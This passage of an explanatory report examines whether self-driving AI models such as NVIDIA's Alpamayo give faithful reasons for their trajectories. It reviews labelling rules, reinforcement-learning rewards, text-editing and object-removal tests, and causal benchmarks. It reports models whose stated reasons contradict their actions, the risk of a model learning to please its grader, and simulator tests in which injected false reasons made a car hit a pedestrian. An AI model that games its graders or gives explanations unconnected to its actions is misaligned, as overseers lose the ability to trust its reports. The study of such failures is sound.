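- **Causes from the future.** Annotators had often watched the whole clip, so they could cite something that happened after the driver had already acted.

The researchers designed the *Chain of Causation* rules to prevent these faults. Each label must name a decision from a fixed list, with at most one about speed (such as yielding or following the vehicle ahead) and one about steering (such as changing lanes or nudging sideways within the lane). Annotators may name any cause, whether or not it is on a list, as long as it directly influenced the decision.

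The strictest rule concerns timing. For a sudden manoeuvre, annotators mark a *keyframe* about half a second before the car's behaviour changes. They first watch only the two seconds before the keyframe and list possible causes. Then they watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did, choose the decision, and write a reason using only the causes on their list. At the crosswalk, an annotator could write that the car yields to the woman waiting at the kerb, but could not mention a child who ran into the road three seconds later.

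A second annotator checks each label, and auditors recheck 10–20% of them. One of their rules is to prefer the immediate cause to background conditions, so if a car stops behind another vehicle at a red light, the label should cite the vehicle. In a similar scene from the London study, Omeiza's system cited the light. Both reasons are sensible, and which one counts as correct depends partly on the labelling rules.

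### Limits of the rules

People labelled or verified only about a tenth of the data. NVIDIA labelled the rest with general vision-language models such as GPT-5, which received the video and the car's later path. NVIDIA told the models to take causes only from the first two seconds, but their input also included the later footage, so excluding later events depended on the models following that instruction.

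To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. Its answers agreed with people's 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. *Alpamayo-R1* gives only this relative improvement, so the share of labels with a wrong cause is unknown. The researchers argue, reasonably, that labels don't have to be perfect to improve a model's driving, but a model trained on labels with wrong causes still learns to give wrong explanations.

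The timing rule may also let labels cite evidence that the released model never receives. Annotators could use two seconds of video before the decision, but the model card specifies an input of 0.4 seconds. If a pedestrian walked behind a van one second before the keyframe, the label could cite the pedestrian even though none of the model's images show them.

A more basic limit is that annotators still inferred the driver's reasons from outside, as they did for BDD-X. The rules remove hindsight and irrelevant detail, but "causation" in the name refers to an observer's judgment of why the driver acted, not to anything inside Alpamayo.

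### Rewarding good reasons and matching actions

The model first learned to imitate the labels and the recorded trajectories. NVIDIA's researchers found that this was not enough, because the model sometimes cited things that were not in the scene or wrote a reason that contradicted its trajectory. In one example, the model wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but in the trajectory the car stopped partway and never started again.

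They then added reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces a group of outputs, each with a reason and a trajectory, and each output i receives a reward rᵢ. Training makes an output more likely if its reward is above the group's average r̄, according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

If three outputs have rewards of 3, 4 and 5, their advantages are −1, 0 and +1. Another term keeps the model from drifting too far from its earlier version.

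The researchers combined three kinds of reward:

- **Reasoning.** Another AI model compares the reason with the label and grades it from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the behaviour and the causes fully agree with the label, and a 1 means that the behaviour is wrong.
- **Consistency.** Software checks whether the action in the text matches the trajectory. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
- **Trajectory quality.** The model loses reward for collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path.

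They tested the rewards on a small version of Alpamayo-R1 with 0.5 billion parameters. The table gives results for the most likely of six outputs per scene:

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement between reason and action | ADE | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
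| + reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning brought the reasons much closer to the labels, but they matched the model's own actions less often. Someone judging the model only by its reasons would have concluded that it had improved. The grade measures plausibility, because it compares each reason with an observer's label. The reasons became more plausible even as they matched the model's actions less often, and that match is a necessary condition for faithfulness.

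The consistency reward raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.85 without lowering the grade. NVIDIA's headline improvement of 37% is the increase from 0.62, the agreement with imitation alone, to 0.85. With all the rewards, agreement was 0.83, so about one output in six still failed the check. The agreement score and the grade both come from the graders that supplied the rewards. A model may learn to satisfy a particular grader, so a separate test would be better evidence.

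### What the consistency check can detect

The check first converts the trajectory into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". It then extracts the intended action from the text and uses fixed rules to compare it with those movements, for both speed and steering. If the text is "slowing for the pedestrian" but the trajectory speeds up, the output fails, because a reason for slowing down cannot explain acceleration.

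However, the check doesn't test the cause given in the sentence. Suppose the model slows because of the shadow at the crosswalk. "Slowing for the pedestrian" would pass because the car does slow down, and so would "slowing for the cyclist", even with no cyclist there. The reasoning grade should penalise the cyclist explanation, since the label doesn't mention one, but it would reward the pedestrian explanation, since a human annotator would probably have cited her too. A model that reacts to shadows could therefore get full marks on both the check and the reasoning grade.

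The check also cannot establish that the text influenced the trajectory, since training could have made the two agree by changing either one. The trajectories did change when the researchers added the consistency reward, and their average distance from the human's path fell from 2.19 m to 1.92 m. This could reflect a stronger link between text and path, or general improvement from the extra training signal.

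The check gives 0 whenever the software can't recognise a decision in the text, so some reasons it counts as contradictions may be accurate but unusually worded.

During training, the language model learns to write trajectories itself, as 128 symbols that stand for rounded accelerations and curvatures. NVIDIA's researchers chose this form partly because it makes reinforcement learning easier. But when the model drives, a separate decoder produces the trajectory. It is unclear from the results whether the agreement scores refer to the symbols or to the decoder's trajectories. If they refer to the symbols, the agreement with the text may not fully carry over to the path the car follows.

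The first public release did not have this training and had learned only by imitation, according to the code page for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*. In a forum post, *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, a user called dedarrow reported that the model's text often contradicted its path in simulation. In one case, the reason was "nudge left to pass parked car" but the trajectory curved right, and collisions followed. This is one user's report, but it fits the low agreement of 0.62 that NVIDIA measured after imitation alone.

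NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to Alpamayo 1.5, which it released in March 2026. Manalu and colleagues still found cases in which altering an image changed the model's stated reason but barely changed its trajectory.

### Does writing a reason improve the driving?

On recorded driving, Alpamayo-R1 predicted the human's path better than an otherwise similar model that wrote no reasons. In difficult scenes, the error over six seconds fell from 0.994 m to 0.868 m, the source of NVIDIA's headline figure of 12%. In ordinary scenes with route information, it fell from 0.834 m to 0.794 m. These figures count only the best of six predicted trajectories, but a car can follow only one, which has to be chosen before the best is known.

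The researchers then tested the models closed-loop in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's reconstructed-driving simulator, on 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. The 7 January 2026 revision of *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model reduced close encounters with other road users by 35%. The first version, from October 2025, reports a 35% reduction in leaving the road and a 25% reduction in close encounters, and NVIDIA's research page for *Alpamayo-R1* still gives these older figures.

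The latest figure is the one to use, but the first version supplies error margins:

| As labelled in the first version | Without reasons | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Kilometres between events, ignoring rear-end encounters | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

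The labels in the first two rows were probably swapped. *Training Cars to Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 17% and 11% as the rates of close encounters, which matches the revised headline. The distances also suggest a swap. Ignoring rear-end encounters more than doubled the distance between events for the model without reasons, from 0.38 to 0.86 km. That could not have happened if close encounters of every kind had made up only 4 of that model's 21 percentage points.

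With 75 scenarios, a fall from 17% to 11% is a fall from about 13 close encounters to about 8. The table doesn't define its margins. If they are standard errors, the 6-point difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In the last row of the table, which excludes rear-end encounters, the two models travelled almost exactly the same distance between events. Other vehicles in these tests followed their recorded paths and could not brake for the car in front, so a model that drove more slowly than the original human driver could be hit from behind without being at fault. Much of the 35% may therefore reflect how well Alpamayo-R1 kept pace with the recorded drive.

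Better driving would not mean the reasons are faithful either. Learning to write about construction barriers may help a network notice them even if a particular sentence it writes doesn't affect its path.

### The road test

NVIDIA also tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car in urban traffic. The researchers report that it handled complex situations "without human intervention". They illustrate only one example, an intersection where the car slows for a red light, waits, and turns after the light changes to green. They call the model's reasoning traces there clear and concise.

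The account of the road test doesn't give the distance, the number of routes or events, how many reasons anyone checked, or how many were wrong. The revised abstract, the model card and NVIDIA's August fact sheet, *LLM Info* (2026), mention the test but add none of these figures. Without the distance, the result is hard to judge, because driving one kilometre without intervention is much easier than driving 10,000.

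The researchers conclude from the road test that improvements in simulation carry over to real driving. But they report no comparable drive by the model that doesn't write reasons, so the test can't show that writing reasons made any difference on the road. Stopping at a red light is also easy to explain, because nearly any observer would give the same reason.

The test did show that a model can write reasons fast enough to drive. One complete cycle took 99 milliseconds, just under the 100 that the researchers treat as the usual limit:

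| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3.4 ms |
| Processing the inputs | 16.5 ms |
| Writing the reason (40 tokens) | 70 ms |
| Producing the trajectory | 8.8 ms |

A token is a word or part of a word, so the 40-token reason is roughly 30 words long. Generating it took about 70 milliseconds, or 70% of the total time, and the same system without it needed 29 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in those 70 milliseconds. Each token took about 1.75 milliseconds, so one more would have pushed the total past the limit. A scene with several relevant road users might need a longer explanation than the limit allows.

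NVIDIA measured these times on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics processor, rather than on DRIVE AGX Thor, its computer for production vehicles. The paper doesn't give the size of the model used in the timing tests. The result is good evidence that a car can run such a system on board, but not that a production car could run the released 10-billion-parameter model at the same speed.

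### Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super

Alpamayo 1.5 is the same size as its predecessor and added navigation instructions and answers to users' questions. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and can use seven cameras that cover the car's full surroundings. NVIDIA trained it on about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million reasoning traces.

| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
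|---|---|---|---|
| Error on difficult recorded scenes (best of six) | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| AlpaSim score, 913 reconstructed scenes | 0.73 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| LingoQA | Not given | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| Out-of-distribution reasoning | Not given | 0.414 | 0.433 |

*Out-of-distribution* scenes are unlike the data on which a model was trained. Explanations would be most valuable in these scenes, because engineers most need to understand a car's behaviour when it meets something new. More than tripling the driving model's parameters raised its reasoning score on them by only 0.019. GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, scored 0.502 in the same comparison, which was better than the specialised driving model.

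NVIDIA nevertheless says in its announcement that Alpamayo 2 Super ranks first across all the driving benchmarks it evaluated. In its fact sheet, the company puts this claim next to GPT-5.5's higher score and describes both as accurate. Both can be true only if the ranking leaves out GPT-5.5.

The reasoning scores have no reported margin of error, so the difference between the two Alpamayo models could be noise. Like the grades in the original paper, they measure agreement with reference labels. NVIDIA has published some of these labels (2,077 human-verified labels for 1,740 clips) but kept those for the test clips private for a public competition.

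The driving scores improved more clearly, with the AlpaSim score nearly doubling between Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. The further rise to 1.50 is within the margins of error. If the score still measures kilometres between events, as it did in the original paper, the newest model had an event about every 1.5 km in these scenes.

### Whose reason is it when a smaller model drives?

Alpamayo-R1 drove a test car in 2025, but NVIDIA doesn't present its successors as software to run in cars. They are "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes", according to the fact sheet. NVIDIA had already taken this position when it announced the family in January 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*. Developers are supposed to use *distillation*, in which a small student model learns to reproduce a large teacher model's outputs or internal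 features. The student then runs in the car.

This adds another step between the reason and the action. Suppose Alpamayo 2 Super slows at the crosswalk because of the waiting woman, and its reason is faithful. If crosswalks with pedestrians also tend to have trees and shadows in the thousands of examples the student learns from, a student with less capacity might learn to slow for the shadow. The two models would choose the same path on most roads, but "slowing for the pedestrian" would be true only of the teacher. The difference would appear only when a pedestrian waited in full sunlight or a shadow fell across an empty crosswalk.

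A student could also learn to write its own reasons, but it would learn by imitating the teacher's sentences, and imitation alone gave Alpamayo-R1 an agreement of only 0.62 between reason and action. Developers would have to test the student's reasons separately, even if the teacher had passed every test. Writing reasons would also make the time limit harder to meet, because the reason took most of the 99 milliseconds on a workstation processor.

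If the student writes no reasons, engineers could send its recordings to the teacher after a drive and ask for an explanation. NVIDIA's tools already allow something close to this. According to an NVIDIA developer guide, Alpamayo 2 Super can label driving clips with causes, and by default it receives the car's future path when it does so. If no future path exists, developers can supply a predicted one. The model then writes a reason that fits the path it was given. The Chain of Causation labels were always made this way, and the method works well for producing training data. But if it were used to explain why a student model chose a path, the result would be a rationalisation by another system that had no access to the student.

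The accuracy of these automatic labels is also uncertain. NVIDIA reports a similarity of 0.652 with experts' labels on 8,000 clips, as judged by one of its own models, compared with 0.450 for a general model, Qwen3-VL 32B. The guide gives the same two numbers for a different test, in which the models answered questions about scenes, so one pair may be a copying error.

The teacher's reasons can still help engineers find faults in a student. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using the large model to evaluate smaller ones. If the teacher stops for a pedestrian and the student keeps going, the teacher's reason suggests that the student may have missed the pedestrian. This is only a hypothesis, because the reason explains the teacher's action and not the student's. Engineers can test it by editing the pedestrian out of the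 recorded images and running the student again.

Agreement between the two models is harder to interpret, because two systems can brake at the same crosswalk for different reasons. DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that after an accident, an engineer could read Alpamayo's reasoning to find out why it made a decision. But if a student model was driving the car, that reasoning would come from a model that was not in the car.

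## Changing the stated reason and watching the trajectory

An engineer can test whether a model's reason influences its trajectory by changing the reason and having the model plan again from the same images. If "slowing for the pedestrian" becomes "keeping speed because the road is clear" and the trajectory hardly moves, the reason had little influence on it. In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea published this test of four VLAs on scenes recorded on real roads. Earlier researchers had tested the influence of reasons less directly, by training models that wrote no reasons and checking whether they planned any worse.

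### Retraining without reasons, images or text inputs

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built about 50,000 training examples from nuPlan's recordings of human driving. Each example paired camera images and text describing the car's current motion, recent path and navigation goal with a written reason and the human's trajectory. GPT-4.1 was given the human's future path when it wrote the reasons, which makes them rationalisations.

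The researchers then trained several versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, and tested each on a sample of nuPlan scenarios. These are the planning scores over three seconds, out of 100:

| Inputs | Writes a reason? | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text | Yes | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and text | No | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Text only | No | 92.92 | 92.54 |
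| Images only | Yes | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasons made almost no difference, even when the images were left out too. Only removing the text inputs seriously hurt performance. Song and colleagues therefore proposed the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*, that these models learn to plan mainly from the text inputs and that the reason is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator".

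The ablation can't show whether any particular model uses its stated reason, because each row of the table is a different model. A model trained without reasons may reach the same score another way, even if the model that writes them depends on them. The score without images is high because the test covers only three seconds, and a car's recent motion predicts most of what it will do in that time. Similarly, speed and acceleration alone were enough to match the best early results on nuScenes.

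Manalu and colleagues object that the study never edited the reasons of a fixed model. The ablation did not, but a revised version of the paper includes one such test. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the model's reason with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. This is useful evidence, but only for a model they had trained themselves. The score can also stay the same while the trajectory changes, because two different paths past a parked van can both be safe.

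Another of their tests is harder to explain away. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, without changing the images. In every output they inspected (they do not say how many), the model still gave correct reasons for the original turn but planned a turn in the opposite direction.

### Editing the reasons of a fixed model

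Manalu and colleagues used four models as their developers had released them. They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, and AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 on 349 events from PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles. Each model first wrote its own reason. The researchers then changed that text in one of five ways and had the model produce a new trajectory:

| Edit | What the planner receives | Example |
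|---|---|---|
| Delete | No reason | An empty space |
| Filler | Meaningless text of the same length | Dots and line breaks |
| Swap | A decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating behind another vehicle |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision | Nudging left around a truck becomes nudging right |
| Negate | A fixed template that reverses the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear |

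A network may react to any new wording, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reason and subtracted the effect. With D as the distance between two trajectories (here the ADE), the effect of an edit in one scene is

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

If the "mistake" edit moved the trajectory by an average of 0.9 m and the paraphrase moved it by 0.2 m, the changed meaning would account for 0.7 m. Across all scenes, the average effect of this edit on Alpamayo 1.5 was 0.639 m.

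To judge whether that is a lot, the researchers also blanked the cameras, which moved the same model's trajectory by 3.28 m:

0.639 / 3.28 ≈ 0.19

Reversing the decision in the text thus had about 19% of the effect of taking away the images. The same division gives these figures for all the models and edits:

| Effect as a share of camera blanking | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
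| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI) | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI) | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (PhysicalAI) | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted much more to missing text than to changed meaning. Averaged over both models, deleting the reason or replacing it with dots had 15.7% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three edits that changed the decision had 3.3%. The planners' output apparently depends on having some text where the reason goes, but the content of that text matters little. AutoVLA's response to the "mistake" edit was larger than the average, at 8% to 10%. The result for ORION is also less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers edited only the justification that follows its recommended action, which may have left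 the recommendation in place.

Alpamayo 1.5 did the opposite. All three changes of meaning moved its trajectory, but deleting the reason moved it only 0.005 m more than rewording it did. A wrong reason can therefore change the model's path, yet the model plans almost the same path without a reason. The images and motion history seem to be enough to produce the trajectory, which is a problem for using the reason as an explanation.

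The 19% is not the text's share of the decision, because blank cameras are an extreme input and the right size for a response depends on the manoeuvre. A car that nudges right instead of left might end up 2 m from its original end point. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes evenly to a stop over 6.4 seconds ends up 32 m short of where it would have been at constant speed. The "mistake" edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's end point by an average of 2.09 m more than a paraphrase did. This could mean that the model fully followed the edits in scenes with small nudges, or that it responded only weakly in scenes with stops. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often the trajectory carried out the edited decision, which would have distinguished between the two.

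### The same test in a simulator

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested three of the same models in CARLA. They also began by feeding each model its own unedited reason through the editing software. This changed nothing in any of 24 experiments, so they could attribute any later change to the new text.

On an empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel less far when it was given a false reason to brake. Citing a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 m, and citing a car shortened it by 0.39 m. A reason to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. The effect built up when the model was driving, and after 5.9 seconds of repeated reasons citing a non-existent car, the vehicle had travelled 20 m less than usual. Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same directions, but three to five times more weakly.

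ORION also shortened its planned path by an average of 0.44 m when it received a reason to brake. But the same words in random order shortened the path by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 m. The planner was evidently responding to patterns in the text unrelated to the stated reason.

Checking only whether text and action matched would have reversed the ranking of the models. ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its action in at least 74% of cases in every type of scene and at every distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13%, partly because it kept generating reasons to slow down after the car had almost stopped. ORION's text and path probably agree because both respond to the same images.

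If the stated reason influences the trajectory, a false reason can cause a crash. The researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 the false reason that the road was clear. It hit the pedestrian in all four runs, although it had always stopped when it generated its own reasons. It crashed in three of four runs when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, and never crashed when a stopped car was in the lane.

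Alpamayo's developers trained it on real footage, so CARLA's images were unfamiliar. They probably provided weaker evidence, which gave the text more influence, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the model's responses as an upper limit. Manalu and colleagues used recorded scenes, which are closer to its training data, and there too Alpamayo 1.5 responded to meaning more consistently than the other models.

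### Removing the object named in the reason

Editing the text does not show whether the reason depends on the scene. To test this, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove the object that a model had named as relevant, such as a stopped truck. The model then wrote a new reason and planned a new trajectory.

Software found the named object and traced its outline through every frame and camera view, and people corrected the outlines by hand. Another model, ObjectClear, then replaced the object with plausible background. The researchers chose it after five people rated the results of three removal methods for realism and completeness. ObjectClear averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, largely because it also removes shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded edits that left a visible clue, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. After this,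 157 removed objects remained for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

None of the new reasons implied that the removed object was still present or relevant. This is a good result for grounding, and better than expected given the models that answered driving questions equally well with black images. But the trajectories did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original output said the car was nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the stated reason changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed almost the same.

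Either the truck had not caused the original path, or something else in the input was enough to preserve it. The researchers left the record of the car's recent motion unchanged, so if the human driver had already begun to steer around the truck, the model still received that movement after they removed the truck. Testing only moments before the driver reacted would avoid this problem.

ObjectClear removes a pedestrian's shadow along with the pedestrian, so if a model is slowing for the shadow, the removal still makes "slowing for the pedestrian" look correct. Manalu and colleagues describe the mismatches between new reasons and trajectories but don't count them, so readers can't tell whether they are rare.

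Some evidence suggests that reasons and trajectories usually change together. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs in eight ways across 1,996 clips. The trajectory moved by an average of 21.8 m when the stated reason changed, compared with 4.1 m when it stayed the same. A changed reason is therefore a useful warning sign, but the result does not show that the reason caused the trajectory to change, because a badly disturbed image could have altered both.

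### Stated direction and actual direction

The simplest of the KAIST tests changes nothing. Manalu and colleagues picked out the scenes in which a model's reason committed it to moving left or right, then checked whether its trajectory ended to the left or right of where it began. For a share p of n scenes, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Alpamayo 1.5, p is 71/155, or 0.458, and the margin is 0.078. The interval therefore runs from 38% to 54%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

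| | Direction agreed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 187 of 202 | 93% | 89–96% |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI) | 66 of 74 | 89% | 82–96% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (PhysicalAI) | 71 of 155 | 46% | 38–54% |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI) | 59 of 121 | 49% | 40–58% |

ORION committed itself to a direction too rarely for a result.

The trajectories' end points show the same pattern. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's typical "left" trajectory ended 7.06 m to the side of its typical "right" one. The gap was 0.01 m for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.27 m for Alpamayo-R1.

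Changing AutoVLA's stated reasons had little effect on its trajectory, so the high agreement between the two does not mean the reasons are faithful. The model also receives a driving instruction as input. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the trajectory can each follow it independently.

Road curvature, rather than a real mismatch between reasons and trajectories, might explain Alpamayo's low agreement, and this needs checking. Its reasons often describe a small nudge within the lane, but the position of the end point also depends on the shape of the road. A car that travels a distance s around a bend of radius R ends up roughly s²/(2R) to one side of its original heading. Over 64 m, a bend with a radius of 500 m shifts the car by 4.1 m, so a 1 m nudge to the left on a road bending right would count as a move to the right. Over the same distance, any bend with a radius below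 about 2 km is enough to outweigh such a nudge.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports such a case in reconstructed driving. Alpamayo 1.5 generated the explanation that it was nudging left around a trash bin, but its trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of its initial heading because the lane curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, as stated. Scoring by the end point would have counted this as a contradiction.

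A car can also move out around a parked truck and return to the middle of its lane within the trajectory's 6.4 seconds, in which case the end point doesn't reflect the nudge. This could help explain a gap as small as 0.01 m. Bends alone explain it less well, because left and right bends should partly cancel out over many scenes, and faithful 1 m nudges to each side would tend to leave a gap of about 2 m.

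Given this objection, 46% can't be taken as Alpamayo 1.5's rate of agreement. But the objection doesn't show that the model's trajectories match its reasons. Yu and colleagues had people compare the two, using video and an overhead view of the path. They first set aside 50 of 150 reasons as unreliable, mostly because those reasons cited things that the images did not support. In 26 of the remaining 100 pairs, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre.

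That figure covers speed as well as steering, and sideways moves may be less consistent. Only 16 of the 42 reasons for lane changes were reliable enough to stay in the comparison, so it includes relatively few of the manoeuvres that gave Alpamayo trouble in the KAIST test. One person labelled most of the pairs. The researchers also picked scenes for variety, so the 26% inconsistency rate does not describe ordinary driving. Inconsistent trajectories were unsafe more often (seven of 26) than consistent ones (two of 74).

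### How these figures fit with NVIDIA's 0.85

NVIDIA's reported consistency score of 0.85 for Alpamayo-R1 does not contradict the agreement of about half, because the two figures describe different models. The 0.85 is for a small version that NVIDIA had rewarded for consistency. The released Alpamayo-R1 had learned only by imitation, and the small version scored 0.62 at that stage. Alpamayo 1.5 did have reinforcement learning, but the 0.85 comes from a different model.

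The choice of scenes also affects measured consistency. *Alpamayo-R1* reports consistency over NVIDIA's full set of test scenes, including those in which the car keeps to its lane or slows behind another vehicle, while the KAIST figure covers only reasons that specify left or right. If Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories had matched its reasons in all of the other 194 PhysicalAI events, its overall agreement would have been (194 + 71)/349, or 76%, despite doing no better than chance on direction.

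NVIDIA's check also uses the whole sequence of movements in a trajectory, whereas the KAIST test uses only the end point. A left lane change means steering left and then right to straighten up, so a check on the whole sequence can recognise a manoeuvre on a bend, where the end point alone does not show it.

NVIDIA's check may not recognise such manoeuvres reliably. Yu and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, though their version may differ from the original, and ran it on their 100 pairs. It passed 78, which would give a score of 0.78, close to the 74 that people had judged consistent. But it often disagreed with people about individual pairs. They had judged 17 of the 78 passed pairs inconsistent, and 13 of the 22 failed pairs consistent.

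## Testing whether models know which objects matter

A model can give a reason that matches the planned manoeuvre but cites the wrong object. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which objects in a scene matter. It draws on 850 recorded scenes from nuScenes and contains 7,285 questions and 1,000 reference trajectories.

### Active, dormant and distractor objects

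Suppose a car drives through an intersection on a green light. A pedestrian is near the crosswalk, and another car is parked on the right shoulder. The green light is *active* because it is the reason the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is *dormant* because she doesn't affect the car yet but would if she stepped into the road. The parked car is a *distractor* because it is visible but couldn't plausibly affect the moving car. An explanation that cited the parked car would be grounded, since the parked car is there, but it would be wrong about what mattered.

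More exactly, let S be the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading. An object X is active if

S(scene) ≠ S(scene without X)

where "without X" means that X was absent for the whole of the previous two seconds. This window covers causes that have already done their work, such as a green light the car has just passed. An object is dormant if it is not active but could become so within half a second through one realistic movement of its own. Any other visible road user is a distractor.

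The formula fails when two causes are each sufficient. If a car waits behind another vehicle at a red light, removing either one leaves it waiting, so the formula would count neither as active. The labelling rules therefore keep both as active, which is sensible but departs from the definition. An earlier benchmark, *CausalAgents* (2022), had a related problem. Five people per scene marked the road users that affected the car, and the benchmark tested motion-prediction models by removing the others. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that people had judged road users one at a time, while the test removed them in groups. Removing a group can have an effect even when removing any one of its members would not.

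Some of the boundaries between objects that matter and distractors are conventions. A parked car whose door might open counts as a distractor, although a driving instructor might well mention it. A pedestrian near a crosswalk who is facing away from the road also counts as a distractor.

As in other recorded datasets, the labels describe what mattered to the human driver, not to the model being tested.

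### Levels of causal question

Chembu and colleagues sort their questions using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, set out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). At the intersection, the levels look like this:

- *Association* asks what tends to occur together, P(y | x). When the car proceeds, which other things are usually present?
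- *Intervention* asks what would follow if somebody changed something, P(y | do(x)). What would the car do if the light turned red?
- *Counterfactual* questions ask about a different past, given what actually happened. The car did proceed, so would it still have done so if the light had been red?

Cross traffic is usually stopped while the car proceeds, because the same signals control both. A model that had learned only associations might therefore treat stopped cross traffic as a reason to go. But stopping the cross traffic would not turn the car's own light green, so this intervention would not make the car go.

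Counterfactuals require the most information. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), controlled experiments can answer questions about interventions, but counterfactuals need a full causal model, including assumptions about mechanisms. For example, if a red light had been green, the vehicle waiting ahead would have moved too, so an answer that changed the light but left that vehicle in place would be wrong.

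The benchmark also has a preliminary level, causal discovery, in which the model only has to identify the cause. In one question, the model must choose what is allowing the car to turn left, and the options include the green signal and a tanker truck that has left a gap.

### How people corrected the labels

Chembu and colleagues took about four moments from each scene and discarded those with no relevant road users or no visible explanation for the car's behaviour. For each of the remaining 3,189 moments, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a *causal graph*, a diagram of which objects affect the car and each other. Claude received images from four cameras, overhead maps, and the position and speed of each road user.

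People then reviewed every graph and edited 46% of them. Most edits changed an object's class, usually from cause to distractor. Reviewers changed objects to distractors 1,739 times and made the opposite change only 314 times, so far too many objects in the drafts were labeled as having an effect.

Fixed rules also changed 69% of the graphs. Chembu and colleagues describe these rules as running before human review. If so, the original drafts needed correction more often than the 46% figure suggests. One rule marked every road user behind the car as a distractor. That is usually right when a car drives straight ahead, but a driver who delays a lane change is often waiting for a vehicle behind.

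Two people independently labelled 50 moments. Their agreement on the three classes was 0.81 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For dormant objects alone it was 0.63, because people disagreed about what a pedestrian was likely to do next. In a separate audit of 365 finished questions, a new annotator disagreed with the published answer on three (0.82%).

The 46% is not the error rate of a typical written reason, because each graph covers many objects and a single mistake was enough to require an edit, while a one-sentence reason may name only one cause. Chembu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have been imperfect. But Claude had positions and speeds that a model labelling plain video would lack, and it still needed frequent correction. For *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote reasoning traces from driving video and was told to use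 only what was visible. General models also labelled about 90% of the training data for Alpamayo-R1.

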